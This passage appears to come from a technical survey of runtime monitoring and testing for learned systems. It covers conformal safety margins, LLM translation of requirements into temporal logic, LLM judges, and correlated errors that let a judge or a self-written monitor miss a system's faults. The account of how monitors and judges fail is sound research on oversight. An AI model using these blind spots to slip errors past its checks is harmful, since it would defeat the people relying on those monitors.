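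They also tested two methods that predict risk directly from the readings without modelling the system: a regression, and a neural network combined with conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into error bounds. Both were less accurate than the interval monitor, whose false alarm rate stayed close to that of the ideal monitor. But the extra caution takes more computation, as their measurements on a 2,161-state version of the robot task show:

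| Monitor | Time to learn | Time per risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary Markov model | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| interval model with directed sampling | 110 s | 20 ms |
| regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| neural network with conformal prediction | 345 s (on a graphics processor) | 1.6 ms |

Directed sampling brought the monitor much closer to the ideal in some benchmarks and made little difference in others. The method also worked poorly on large models. On an aircraft model with 10,760 states, every monitor's estimates were far from the ideal, perhaps because collisions were so rare, and learning a model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours.

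A learned model can also have the wrong states, which more data may not fix. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the system's variables from the learner in a model of the game snakes and ladders, even the interval monitor underestimated the risk on a significant number of traces. The intervals allow for uncertainty about how likely each transition between states is, but engineers still have to choose the right variables.

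## Predicting a violation before it happens

An ordinary monitor often raises its alarm too late. If an aircraft must stay above 750 metres, the monitor outputs "false" only once the aircraft is below that height. A warning two seconds earlier might leave time to pull up. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) calls such early warning predictive monitoring. Its purpose is to gain time to act, for example by switching to a fallback.

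A predictive monitor needs a description of how the run could continue, which engineers can write by hand. In *Predictive Varanus* (2026), a trusted model of the system lists the possible event sequences. The monitor considers only those continuations, so it can reach a verdict earlier than a monitor that has to allow for every continuation. It also checks the observed events against the model to distinguish a broken rule from a system that no longer matches its model.

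Many physical systems have no such model, or have one that takes too long to explore while the system runs. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti train a neural network to imitate a slow model checker, using states the checker has already labelled. The network is fast, but it is trained on verdicts for a single rule, so a new rule requires retraining.

In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) train a forecaster to predict the next states from those observed so far. The monitor adds the predicted states to the observed trace and checks the rule on the combined trace. The same forecaster works for any rule about those states, but its forecasts can be wrong, so the monitor needs a measure of how reliable they are.

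### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Suppose one forecast puts the aircraft 1 metre above the limit and another puts it 300 metres above. The rule holds in both, but a forecast error of 10 metres could reverse only the first verdict. The monitor therefore needs to compute the margin by which the rule holds.

Signal temporal logic (STL) provides one. It is a relative of LTL for measurements that vary over time, such as altitude or speed, and its rules can include time limits. Each rule has a robustness score, which is positive if the rule holds and negative if it fails. The size of the score shows by how much. The score of a complex rule comes from the scores of its parts:

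| Rule | Robustness |
|---|---|
| a measurement is at least some limit | the measurement minus the limit |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| A holds throughout an interval | the smallest score of A in the interval |
| A holds at some point in an interval | the largest score of A in the interval |

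If the altitude at four successive moments is 900, 820, 770 and 790 metres, the margins above 750 metres are 150, 70, 20 and 40. The robustness of the rule "always at least 750 metres" is the smallest margin, 20, so every altitude could be up to 20 metres lower without breaking the rule. If the third altitude were 740 metres, the robustness would be −10.

When a rule combines different quantities, such as metres of altitude and degrees of roll, the smaller score may reflect only the choice of units, so engineers need to scale the parts sensibly. Lindemann and colleagues also require every time interval in a rule to be finite, so that a forecast of limited length is enough to check the rule.

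### Turning past errors into a safety margin

Lindemann and colleagues use conformal prediction to work out how much robustness a forecast should show before the monitor relies on it. Their direct method has five steps:

1. Divide the recorded runs into training runs, which train the forecaster, and k calibration runs, which it never sees in training.
2. Cut each calibration run at the moment when the monitor would have to judge it, and forecast the rest.
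3. Give the run a score, its predicted robustness minus its true robustness. A positive score means that the forecast was too optimistic.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the p-th, where p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. Here δ is the accepted probability of error, and the brackets mean "round up". This score is the margin, C.
5. In use, accept a run only if its predicted robustness is greater than C.

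For example, with 19 calibration runs and δ = 10%, p is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The new run's score is unknown until the run ends, but if the run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the joint ranking. It exceeds the 18th calibration score only if it takes 19th or 20th place, and the probability of that is 2 in 20, or 10%.

Suppose the 18th score is 35 metres. If the forecast for a new run has a robustness of 50 metres, the monitor subtracts 35 and accepts the run, because 15 metres remain. If the forecast has a robustness of 20 metres, the result is −15 and the monitor does not accept the run. Not accepting a run is different from predicting that the rule will fail, so to predict failure with the same kind of guarantee, engineers can apply the method to the negated rule.

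The argument does not depend on the forecaster's quality. A poor forecaster makes larger errors, which increase the margin, so the monitor accepts fewer runs. But the argument requires at least (1 − δ)/δ calibration runs, which is 19 for δ = 5%. With fewer, p is larger than k and no finite margin exists.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a detailed simulator of the F-16 fighter aircraft during a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The rule required the aircraft to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. They trained the forecaster, a neural network that reads sequences, on 1,520 runs and kept 5,680 for calibration. With δ = 0.05, p is 5,681 × 0.95, rounded up to 5,397, so the margin was the 5,397th smallest of the 5,680 calibration scores.

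The forecast was too optimistic by no more than the margin in 96 of 100 test runs, close to the intended 95. None of the runs that the monitor accepted broke the rule.

### A bound for every future moment

The direct method gives one number for the whole rule, which does not show what might go wrong or when. Lindemann and colleagues therefore also describe an indirect method, which bounds the forecast error at each future time step. The monitor assumes the worst state within each bound. If the forecast altitude is 800 metres and the bound at that step is 60, the monitor uses 740 metres. An engineer can then see, for example, that the aircraft is at risk only in the last half-second.

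All 200 bounds must hold at the same time. If each could fail with probability 5%, the chance that at least one fails could be much higher. The method therefore divides δ by the number of steps and allows each bound a failure probability of only 0.05/200 = 0.00025, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%. But a bound this reliable needs at least 0.99975/0.00025 = 3,999 calibration runs.

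The F-16 experiment had barely enough calibration runs. For each step, p was 5,681 × 0.99975, rounded up to 5,680, so the bound was the largest error at that step in any calibration run. Again, no accepted test run broke the rule, but the robustness estimates were lower than with the direct method.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that needs far less data. It divides the error at each step by the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs. Each run's score is the largest of these ratios. A single ranking of the scores then covers all the steps, so δ does not have to be split among them, and the minimum for δ = 5% is again 19 calibration runs.

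### Two controllers on a bend

Lindemann and colleagues also tested the direct method in a driving simulator, where a car follows a long 180-degree left turn. They compared two neural network controllers. One had learned to imitate example driving. The other used a barrier function, learned from expert demonstrations, that marks out safe states. For each controller, they used 700 runs for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. The simulator works in real time, so collecting enough runs for the indirect method would have taken too long.

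The "stay" rule limits the car's distance from the centre of the lane to 2.25 after the first ten seconds. Whenever the distance reaches 1.25, the "return" rule requires that a five-second stretch within 1.25 begin in the next five seconds. For a given controller, the same forecaster was used for both rules without retraining.

| Controller | Rule | Test runs within the margin (of 100) | Accepted runs that broke the rule |
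|---|---|---|---|
| imitation | stay | 95 | 1 |
| barrier function | stay | 95 | 0 |
| imitation | return | 98 | 1 |
| barrier function | return | 92 | 2 |

The result of 92 is below the intended 95, but it does not contradict the guarantee. The 95% is an average over all possible sets of 200 calibration runs, and some sets give a margin that is too small. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the distribution of the true success rate for a fixed calibration set. With 200 runs, the rate mostly lies between about 92% and 98%. With the 5,680 runs of the F-16 experiment, the range narrows to between about 94.4% and 95.6%. Testing on only 100 runs adds more random variation.

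The same survey describes a stricter variant for engineers who want assurance about the particular calibration set they have. This variant raises the required rank by an amount that depends on k. In the F-16 case, taking the 5,512th score instead of the 5,397th ensures a success rate of at least 95% for all but 1% of calibration sets. With 200 runs, the same formula gives no finite margin.

### Averages that hide the dangerous runs

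The guarantee is also an average over runs. Suppose 900 of 1,000 flights take place in calm air and 100 in gusts. If the margin is large enough for 891 of the calm flights and 59 of the gusty ones, it is large enough for 950 flights, or exactly 95%. But it is large enough for only 59% of the gusty flights, and the monitor reports the same confidence on those as on calm ones.

In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) study a version of this problem in which a car approaches a junction where either turn would be safe but driving straight on would break a traffic rule. A single range of robustness values that covers all three options is too wide to show which one is dangerous. Accurate forecasts for common options can also make up for poor forecasts for a rare one. Their monitor generates many possible futures, sorts them by option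 and calibrates each option separately. The guarantee then holds for each option, but each needs its own labelled calibration runs, which may be scarce for a rare manoeuvre.

The same problem affects the runs that a monitor accepts. With δ = 5%, the method ensures that at most 5% of all runs are accepted but violate the rule. If the monitor accepts 100 of 1,000 runs, the guarantee allows up to 50 of them to violate the rule, so up to half of its acceptances could be wrong. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a selection problem. A guarantee for all cases may fail for those selected based on their data, and keeping it for the selected cases requires a different calibration. The problem matters most for a monitor that rarely accepts runs, and it did not show up in the F-16 test.

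The F-16 experiment is also limited because its monitor made only one forecast per run, 2.3 seconds after the start. A monitor in service would forecast many times a second, with a new chance of error each time. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) measured the penalty for covering every moment. Its monitors check from images whether a rule has held over the last few moments, rather than forecast whether it will hold, and use conformal prediction to allow for errors in reading the images.

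In a simulation of a robot crossing the paths of pedestrians, one rule held practically all the time. A monitor certified 98.9% of moments as safe when its 90% guarantee applied to a single randomly chosen moment, but only 54.2% when the guarantee applied to all moments of a run together.

The weaker guarantee can hold even when the monitor makes serious errors. Hoxha and colleagues checked a safety rule on recorded traffic from Waymo, where the rule held at about 96% of moments. The monitor's bound was correct more than 90% of the time, as intended, yet the monitor certified 31.9% of the unsafe moments as safe. Unsafe moments were so rare that these errors hardly affected the average. The version that covers whole runs certified none of the unsafe moments as safe, but only 52% of all moments.

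### Calibration in one place, use in another

The ranking argument holds only if new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. This condition fails if engineers calibrate in a simulator and the real aircraft behaves differently. Zhao and colleagues require only that the two distributions differ by no more than a known amount ε.

One way to measure the difference between the two distributions is total variation distance, which is the most that any event's probability can differ between them. If this distance is at most ε, an event with probability 97% in calibration has probability at least 97% − ε in use. To be right with probability 1 − δ in use, the monitor must therefore be right with probability 1 − δ + ε in calibration, which raises the required rank from ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ to ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

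Zhao and colleagues tested the robust method on a simulated swarm of five drones flying among obstacles, with 500 calibration runs, δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.172. It set the margin at the 487th score instead of the 401st, which the ordinary method uses. Over 50 repetitions, its success rate centred above the intended 80%. The ordinary method fell short of 80% when they monitored a rule that also covered communication within the swarm. The robust method's larger margin lowers every robustness estimate, so the monitor accepts fewer runs.

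The method can handle only small shifts. With total variation distance, the margin becomes infinite once ε reaches δ, because the monitor would have to be right in 100% of calibration cases. A monitor with δ = 5% can therefore cover only shifts below 0.05. In the drone experiment, the only change was that the reference speed fell from 6 to 5.9, less than 2%, yet this produced the estimated shift of 0.172. A monitor with δ = 5% would have had no finite margin for it. The limits are different for other measures of distance.

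The engineer also has to choose ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it by comparing the scores of calibration runs with those of 500 runs at the new speed. That is reasonable for testing the method, but an engineer who had 500 runs from real use could calibrate on them directly. Without such data, the engineer has to judge how much change to allow for, and Zhao and colleagues suggest treating ε as a design setting. If the real shift is larger than ε, the guarantee no longer applies, and detecting this requires a separate method.

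In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a small amount of data from real use to estimate how much more or less likely each calibration run would be in use, and weight the scores accordingly. If gusty flights are three times as common in use as in calibration, their scores count three times as much. Wang and colleagues apply this to STL rules learned from data. However, the weights may be inaccurate, and weighting cannot make up for conditions that never occurred in calibration.

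### Separating the logged past from the predicted future

Some systems produce many forecasts at once. A self-driving car may generate thousands of possible plans, each with a prediction of what the car and the traffic around it would do, and then choose one. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) proposes a logic for checking such plans. Each rule has a condition on the past and a requirement on the future, such as "if an ambulance has approached and has not yet passed, keep the left lane clear until it passes".

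The monitor checks the condition against the log, updating its result with each new observation. If the condition holds, the monitor checks the requirement on every predicted future and rejects those that violate it; otherwise, the rule rejects none. The car then chooses among the remaining plans. Ulus's tool reads each prediction backwards from its last state, which turns the requirement on the future into one on the past, so the same fast monitoring program can check both the condition and the requirement.

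The monitor has to check every prediction from scratch and finish all the checks before the car's next decision. Ulus notes that modern systems may predict up to 30 seconds ahead, with hundreds of states in each prediction, so the checks can require substantial computation.

This separation shows which part of a verdict rests on observation and which on prediction, but it doesn't give the probability that the prediction is right. A plan can pass every check and still block the ambulance if the ambulance takes an unexpected route. A conformal margin could allow for such errors. However, rejecting plans changes how the car drives, so calibration runs from a car without the monitor would not come from the same distribution as runs in use. Engineers would have to collect new calibration runs with the monitor switched on.

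## Language models as writers of monitors and as judges

Engineers can use a language model to check a system in two ways. The model can draft a specification, a monitor or a test, which ordinary software then runs. It can also act as a judge, reading a record of what the system did and giving a verdict that serves as the check. People and tools can inspect a draft before anyone relies on it, but a judge produces a new verdict for every case, and usually nobody reviews it.

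### From an English sentence to a monitor

Suppose a model has to translate the requirement "acknowledge every request within five seconds" into temporal logic. A correct translation is `G (request → F[0,5] ack)`, where G means "always", the arrow means "if ... then", and F[0,5] means "at some point in the next five seconds".

Ordinary software can turn this formula into a monitor. In a method called progression, the monitor rewrites the formula after each observation to describe what must still happen. If a request arrives at second 10 without an acknowledgement, the monitor keeps the original rule and adds "an acknowledgement within five seconds". One second later the addition becomes "within four seconds". If no acknowledgement has arrived by the end of second 15, the formula becomes false and the monitor reports a violation. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith chose progression in *Formal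 Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) partly because people can read the rewritten formula and see which obligation is still open.

The table below shows the correct formula and three mistranslations. All four are well formed, so they pass a syntax check. The last column shows what happens if a request arrives at second 10 and the acknowledgement comes at second 70.

| Formula | Meaning | Monitor's verdict |
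|---|---|---|
| `G (request → F[0,5] ack)` | every request gets an acknowledgement within five seconds | false at second 15 |
| `G (request → F ack)` | every request gets an acknowledgement at some point | never a definite verdict |
| `request → F[0,5] ack` | a request at second 0 gets an acknowledgement within five seconds | true at second 0 |
| `G (new_request → F[0,5] ack)` | the correct rule, but for an event name that the log never uses | never a definite verdict |

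Only the correct formula leads to an alarm. Without "always", the rule applies only to the first moment, when no request arrives, so it counts as satisfied. The last formula never fails because its condition never occurs, and an if-then rule is true whenever its condition is false.

Language models make such mistakes. *ReasonSTL* (2026) describes a recovery rule that should have applied throughout a 120-second manoeuvre. The model put the rule outside the "always" operator, so a monitor would have checked it only once. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) discusses a requirement that lets operators override an automatic mode except under two special conditions. One model's formula required the override to be available when neither condition held but did not forbid it when either did, so a system that allowed every override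 would have passed.

### How often the translations are right

Newcomb and Ochoa had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents into temporal logic, five times each. About three quarters of the 450 formulas were right. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right in 83% of its attempts, and the weakest, GPT 5-mini, in 63%. Among the wrong formulas, 32 left out part of the requirement, and 23 could be true even when the system violated the requirement. The requirement about overrides was the hardest, although it is short, and only 17% of its translations were right. Given five attempts, each model found a correct formula for at least 87% of the requirements, but someone who can read temporal logic then has to pick it out.

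GPT-4o, an older model, did worse on harder material. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested it without examples on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, and the model translated 49 (44%) correctly. One of its incorrect formulas would have caused false alarms because it required an output to change at the moment the system entered a mode, which the requirement did not demand.

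Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated random LTL formulas, turned them into English with fixed rules, and had language models reword the sentences, which gave 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a formula with the right meaning in 69% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 67%. Success rates fell as the formulas became more complex, but sentence length had little effect. When the abstract symbols were replaced with coloured regions that a robot had to visit or avoid, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 48% of cases.

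Some of these failures come from the tests themselves. In the study by Bayat and colleagues, people reviewed the sentences that no model had translated correctly, and their corrections raised average success by about ten percentage points. Test flaws can also make models look better than they are. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) found in *NeuroSTAR* that 76 of the 100 test items in one widely used benchmark also appeared in its training data.

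English requirements can also be ambiguous. In "whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", the condition could mean that neither holds or that they do not both hold. In *LTLGuard*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 36 difficult sentences. After they removed stored examples that resembled the test sentences, the system matched the expert's formula in 50% of cases and gave a plausible reading in 64%. The more generous score is fairer to the model but less relevant to safety, because a monitor has to use one reading, and a plausible reading that the engineer did not intend still produces the wrong alarms.

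These percentages are not comparable, because the studies used different sentences, models and scoring rules. Newer models may do better, but with error rates this large, engineers cannot use a translated formula without checking it.

### Proposals that need no trust

An unreliable model can still be useful if something else, such as a proof checker, catches its mistakes. For this to work, the check must determine whether the exact property people care about holds, and it must not assume that the model's output is correct.

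Zheng and colleagues report that, at the Shonan meeting, Tevfik Bultan presented systems in which language models write inputs meant to trigger a security flaw, and program analysis checks whether they do. Even if only one input in a hundred works, that one demonstrates a real flaw. But if the model also writes the expected output, a failed test shows only that the program's output differs from the model's, and someone has to find out which is wrong.

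Turning an English sentence into a monitor takes two steps, which differ in the same way. The step from formula to monitor is exact, so trusted software can do it. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that this step and the enforcement of rules should remain formal even when a language model drafts the specification. The step from sentence to formula has no exact check. A tool can compare two formulas, but the engineer's intention exists only in English and in the engineer's mind, so there is no correct formula to compare the translation with.

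Several partial checks can still catch some wrong formulas.

A parser can reject malformed formulas, and software can restrict a model to writing well-formed ones. Neither method does much to make the formulas match the requirements. In experiments by Andresel and colleagues, a small model initially wrote valid formulas for 10% of requirements and correct ones for 7%. With the full set of aids, including the parser's error messages and similar solved examples, 93% were valid but only 39% were correct.

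A solver can detect **formulas that can never be true or never be false**, neither of which can be a useful requirement. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a model with this check as part of its reward. After training, 86% of its formulas passed the check, but only 28% had the same meaning as the reference, so at least two thirds of those that passed were wrong by that standard. All three mistranslations in the table above would also pass.

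**Conflicts between requirements.** Andresel and colleagues gave their system three sentences: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. These sentences conflict, as the solver reported. But the clashing formulas also showed that the model had mistranslated "no request shall be granted" as "no request is ever made". Without the third sentence, there would have been no conflict and the error would have gone unnoticed.

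**Comparison with the log.** Zheng and colleagues recommend checking that a generated specification agrees with the system's observed behaviour. For the misnamed event in the table, an engineer could search a year of logs for `new_request`. If it did not appear, the rule had never applied. Engineers can also run the monitor on a trace with a known violation, such as an acknowledgement after 60 seconds, to check that it raises an alarm.

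**Back-translation.** Bayat and colleagues use fixed grammatical rules to turn the formula back into English, which the user must confirm before the system acts on the formula. No language model does this step, so the step cannot repeat the model's original misreading. The user still has to notice that "eventually" has replaced "within five seconds", and Bayat and colleagues leave the effect of confirmation on errors to future work. They found that every controller their software built from a correct formula satisfied that formula.

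### Comparing several translations

Another check is to obtain several translations and look for runs on which they disagree. The system built by Saha and colleagues does this automatically:

1. Two language models, each at two settings for randomness, write four candidate formulas.
2. Software converts each formula into an automaton and finds short traces that one formula allows and another forbids.
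3. A language model reads each trace and decides whether it fits the English text.
4. The candidates' authors, again language models, receive these decisions and revise their formulas. The process repeats until the candidates are close enough.

For the request rule, a trace in which the acknowledgement arrives after 60 seconds would distinguish the correct formula from the one with "eventually". For both people and models, judging one concrete trace is easier than writing a whole formula. Andresel and colleagues describe a tool, LLMon, that instead shows such traces to the user, who can then choose the intended reading.

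After Saha and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from two benchmarks, their system correctly translated 96% of one and all of the other. Prompting the same models once had already given 93% and 97%. The benchmark with real instructions averaged only nine words per sentence, so they also tried 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which averaged 273 words. These sections have no reference formulas, so people checked each formula the system produced by looking at one of the shortest traces that would break it and deciding whether that trace also broke the law. It did in 89 of 106 cases (84%), and the other 17 formulas were wrong. The 89 may still contain errors, because a single trace tests only a small part of a long rule.

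Saha and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the method. If all the candidates contain the same mistake, no trace separates them and the system accepts the formula. They decided not to add another check for this because, in their tests, the models were all right much more often than they were all wrong.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% for translations in open-ended tasks, and it describes provably correct translation as an open problem. It also notes that a model checker can report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan if the formula is wrong. People may then be more confident in the result than they should be, because the later steps are exact.

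*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) turns rules about what groups of agents can achieve together into formulas. Two good translations of the same rule can be hard to compare, because they may name the agents and facts differently and have no shared model. The study therefore uses a language model to judge whether each translation preserves the intended meaning. It uses the model whose judgments agreed best with people's, and this model never grades its own translations.

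### When the model's verdict is the check

Alamdari and colleagues compared judges with a combination of a language model and an ordinary monitor. They collected logs of language-model agents that delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal in a text game, or took a temperature measurement. The agents had rules to follow, such as delivering one package before another, and sometimes broke them. A judge received the rules and the whole log and had to identify every violation. In the combined method, the language model only recorded which facts held at each step, such as "package 1 delivered", and the monitor checked the order and timing of these facts.

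The combined method found violations more reliably. Even small models that only recorded facts matched or outperformed the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges a correct list of facts for every step did not reliably help, so the judges apparently had trouble with the order of events, not just with recognising them.

A separate test with artificial traces supports this explanation. The models had to decide whether one event happened and another followed later. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart. Over longer gaps their error rate rose to nearly 50%, which is close to guessing because half the traces satisfied the rule. The strongest models remained accurate on this simple rule, but they also got worse with distance on a rule that allowed 16 different sequences of events. More rules and more facts per step had similar effects.

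The models in this test had no tools. A judge that could write and run a short program to check the order of events might avoid these errors, but it would then be writing a monitor.

Some facts still need a learned judgement. No exact rule can decide whether an agent "warmly greeted" a customer, so a model has to supply that fact and the monitor will treat it as true. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's definite verdicts are correct if it receives the right facts. Models often supply wrong ones:

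| Task | Share of facts that six models recorded correctly |
|---|---|
| temperature measurement | 98–99% |
| cooking | 87% for the smallest model, 98–99% for the others |
| truck deliveries | 77–79% |

In the truck task, a model with seven billion parameters was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models may have made errors on the same facts, for example because the logs described some events unclearly, but similar average accuracy does not prove this. If they did, one model would be less useful for catching another's mistakes.

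### Errors that the system and the judge share

Suppose a company wants to know how many errors will get past its judge. A common argument has three premises:

1. The system makes an error in 1% of cases.
2. The judge misses 10% of the errors in a test set.
3. The judge also misses 10% of the errors that this system makes.

The judge therefore misses errors in 0.1% of all cases. Out of 10,000 cases, the system gets 100 wrong and the judge passes 10 of them.

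The company can measure the first two numbers separately, but the third premise is an assumption about how they combine. That assumption fails if the judge tends to be wrong on the same cases as the system. For example, the test set might contain errors that people invented, most of them easy to spot, while the system's own errors look convincing to any similar model. If the judge misses 60% of the errors this system makes, 60 of the 100 pass, or 0.6% of all cases, which is six times as many even though both measurements were accurate.

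The same reasoning applies to a second judge. If each judge independently misses 10% of the system's errors, only 1% get past both. But if the second judge misses nine out of ten of the errors that the first one missed, the company pays for two judges and reduces missed errors only from 10% to 9%.

This problem is older than language models. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities worked from the same requirements to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Even the worst version failed on less than 1% of inputs, but two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same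 individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs.

Critics objected that students had written the programs and that the experiment covered only one problem. The experiment cannot show how strongly failures are linked elsewhere, but it does refute the assumption that separately written programs must fail independently. Different programmers can make related mistakes because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. A second program is still useful because it catches every failure it does not share.

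Language models have more in common than those students did, including much of their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one set of questions, they agreed 60% of the time. With four options, random wrong choices would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

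This affects a judge that works out its own answer and compares it with the system's. Suppose the judge also answers half of the system's failed questions incorrectly, and gives the same wrong answer as the system in 60% of those cases. It would then accept 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the system's errors. For open-ended work the figure could be higher or lower, because a judge may recognise a flaw in an answer that it could not have produced.

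One response is to use a judge from a different developer, with different training data. The results on correlated errors suggest that this helps, but that the benefit may shrink as models improve, since the more accurate models shared more of their errors.

Another reply is to use a different kind of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper decision models that score texts against the same criteria. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and running the two in sequence helped little. The study could not separate the possible causes, which include similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters who provided the reference scores. If the raters were inconsistent, some of the shared errors may not be errors.

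Looking for contradictions does not solve the problem either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that models can share a false belief and apply it consistently. When they do, no contradiction appears, and methods that estimate the error rate from how often models agree give bounds that are too optimistic.

A company can replace the third premise with a measurement. Reviewers check a random sample of the system's cases and count how many of the errors the judge missed. The sample includes cases that the judge accepted, because reviewing only the cases it flagged would never reveal the errors it missed. At an error rate of 1%, reviewers need to check about 10,000 cases to find 100 errors.

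The strongest reply is to check by rule wherever a rule exists. A monitor that compares two timestamps has no training data, so it cannot share a model's misconception about them. But the monitor is independent of the system only if its rule was derived independently. If one language model writes both the request handler and the monitor, and interprets "within five seconds" as "eventually" both times, the handler can answer a minute late and the monitor will raise no alarm.

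## Testing a learned component before it is used

A test needs an input and a way to tell whether the output is right. For most inputs that a learned component will receive in use, nobody has written down the right output. This is called the test oracle problem. People can label photographs by hand, but this is slow, and some inputs are hard even for experts to label. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepXplore* that a security professional often cannot tell whether a file is malicious without running it.

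The problem is older than neural networks. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) notes that Elaine Weyuker described "non-testable" programs in 1982. Unlike with a learned component, however, someone has at least decided what ordinary software should compute.

### Checks that need no answer key

Metamorphic testing compares two outputs of the same component. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and checks whether it does. For example, slightly darkening a photograph of a road should not change which way a car steers. Pei and colleagues found a network that steered left on one image and right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. A tester can conclude that at least one output is wrong without knowing where the road goes.

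A network that steered right both times would pass this test, even if the road bent left. Engineers also have to think of each relation and check that the change doesn't affect the correct answer. Marijan and Gotlieb call this work laborious, and note that some altered road images in earlier studies were not realistic enough for testing real systems.

Differential testing gives the same input to several models built for the same task. If two networks classify a picture as a face and a third classifies it as a car, at least one is wrong, although a person may have to find out which. The method misses every error that all the models share, and the experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that even separately written programs share more errors than expected by chance.

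A third approach tests the whole system in a simulator against a rule such as "no collision". Nobody has to label the images, because the simulator places the pedestrians and so has their exact positions. A monitor can use these positions to check the rule, which it could not do from the log of a real car that failed to detect someone. The rule still needs care, because breaking it does not always mean that the pedestrian detector failed. If a simulated pedestrian steps out two metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car reaches them in about 0.14 seconds, which is too soon to stop even if the detector works. A run can also pass when the detector fails, for example if it misses a pedestrian who then turns back.

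### Choosing the tests

Random sampling from recorded use is the simplest way to choose tests, and it shows how often the component fails in conditions like those in the recordings. But it rarely selects the unusual situations in which many failures occur.

A search in a simulator looks for those situations directly. The robustness score from signal temporal logic can guide it, since a lower score means that a run came closer to breaking the rule. Suppose a scenario has two settings, the speed of the car and the moment at which a pedestrian steps out. The search might go as follows:

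1. Run 20 random combinations and record the smallest gap between car and pedestrian in each. The closest run leaves a gap of 2.5 metres.
2. Vary the settings of that run slightly. A pedestrian who steps out 0.3 seconds later reduces the gap to 0.8 metres.
3. Continue from the new closest run until the gap reaches zero or the time runs out.

In a few hundred runs, a search can find a collision that random sampling might not produce in a million. It can also get stuck near a close call that never becomes a collision, even though a different combination of settings would cause one. The search varies only the settings that engineers gave it, so if the scenario has no setting for glare on a wet road, it will not find failures that glare causes.

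Language models can draft test scenarios that engineers did not think of. In a talk that Zheng and colleagues summarise, Xi Zheng described refining these drafts with fuzzing, which runs many varied inputs and varies the promising ones further. The resulting scenarios can reveal failures but cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because how often a situation appears among them is unrelated to how often it occurs on the road.

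### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run, since untested code could contain any bug. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because every input passes through the same code. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the systems they tested, one random input ran all the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons, the small computing units that make up a network.

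They therefore proposed neuron coverage, the fraction of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. In their example, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, so the coverage is 5/8. If a second picture activated two of the other three, coverage would rise to 7/8.

Their tool, DeepXplore, combines this measure with differential testing. It starts from an image that several networks classify in the same way. It then changes the image to make one network less confident in that answer, keep the others confident, and activate a neuron that no test has covered yet. It uses calculus to find the small change to each pixel that does this best. The tool permits only changes that could happen to a real camera, such as different lighting or specks of dirt on the lens, and stops once the networks disagree. On a laptop, it found about one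 image per second on which the networks disagreed, and it found thousands of errors in 15 networks.

These results show that the tool finds errors, but not that neuron coverage is the reason, because the tool was also searching for disagreement. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raised this objection to coverage-based testing in general, arguing that the reported successes were probably due to the search for errors rather than the high coverage.

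### Does higher coverage find more faults?

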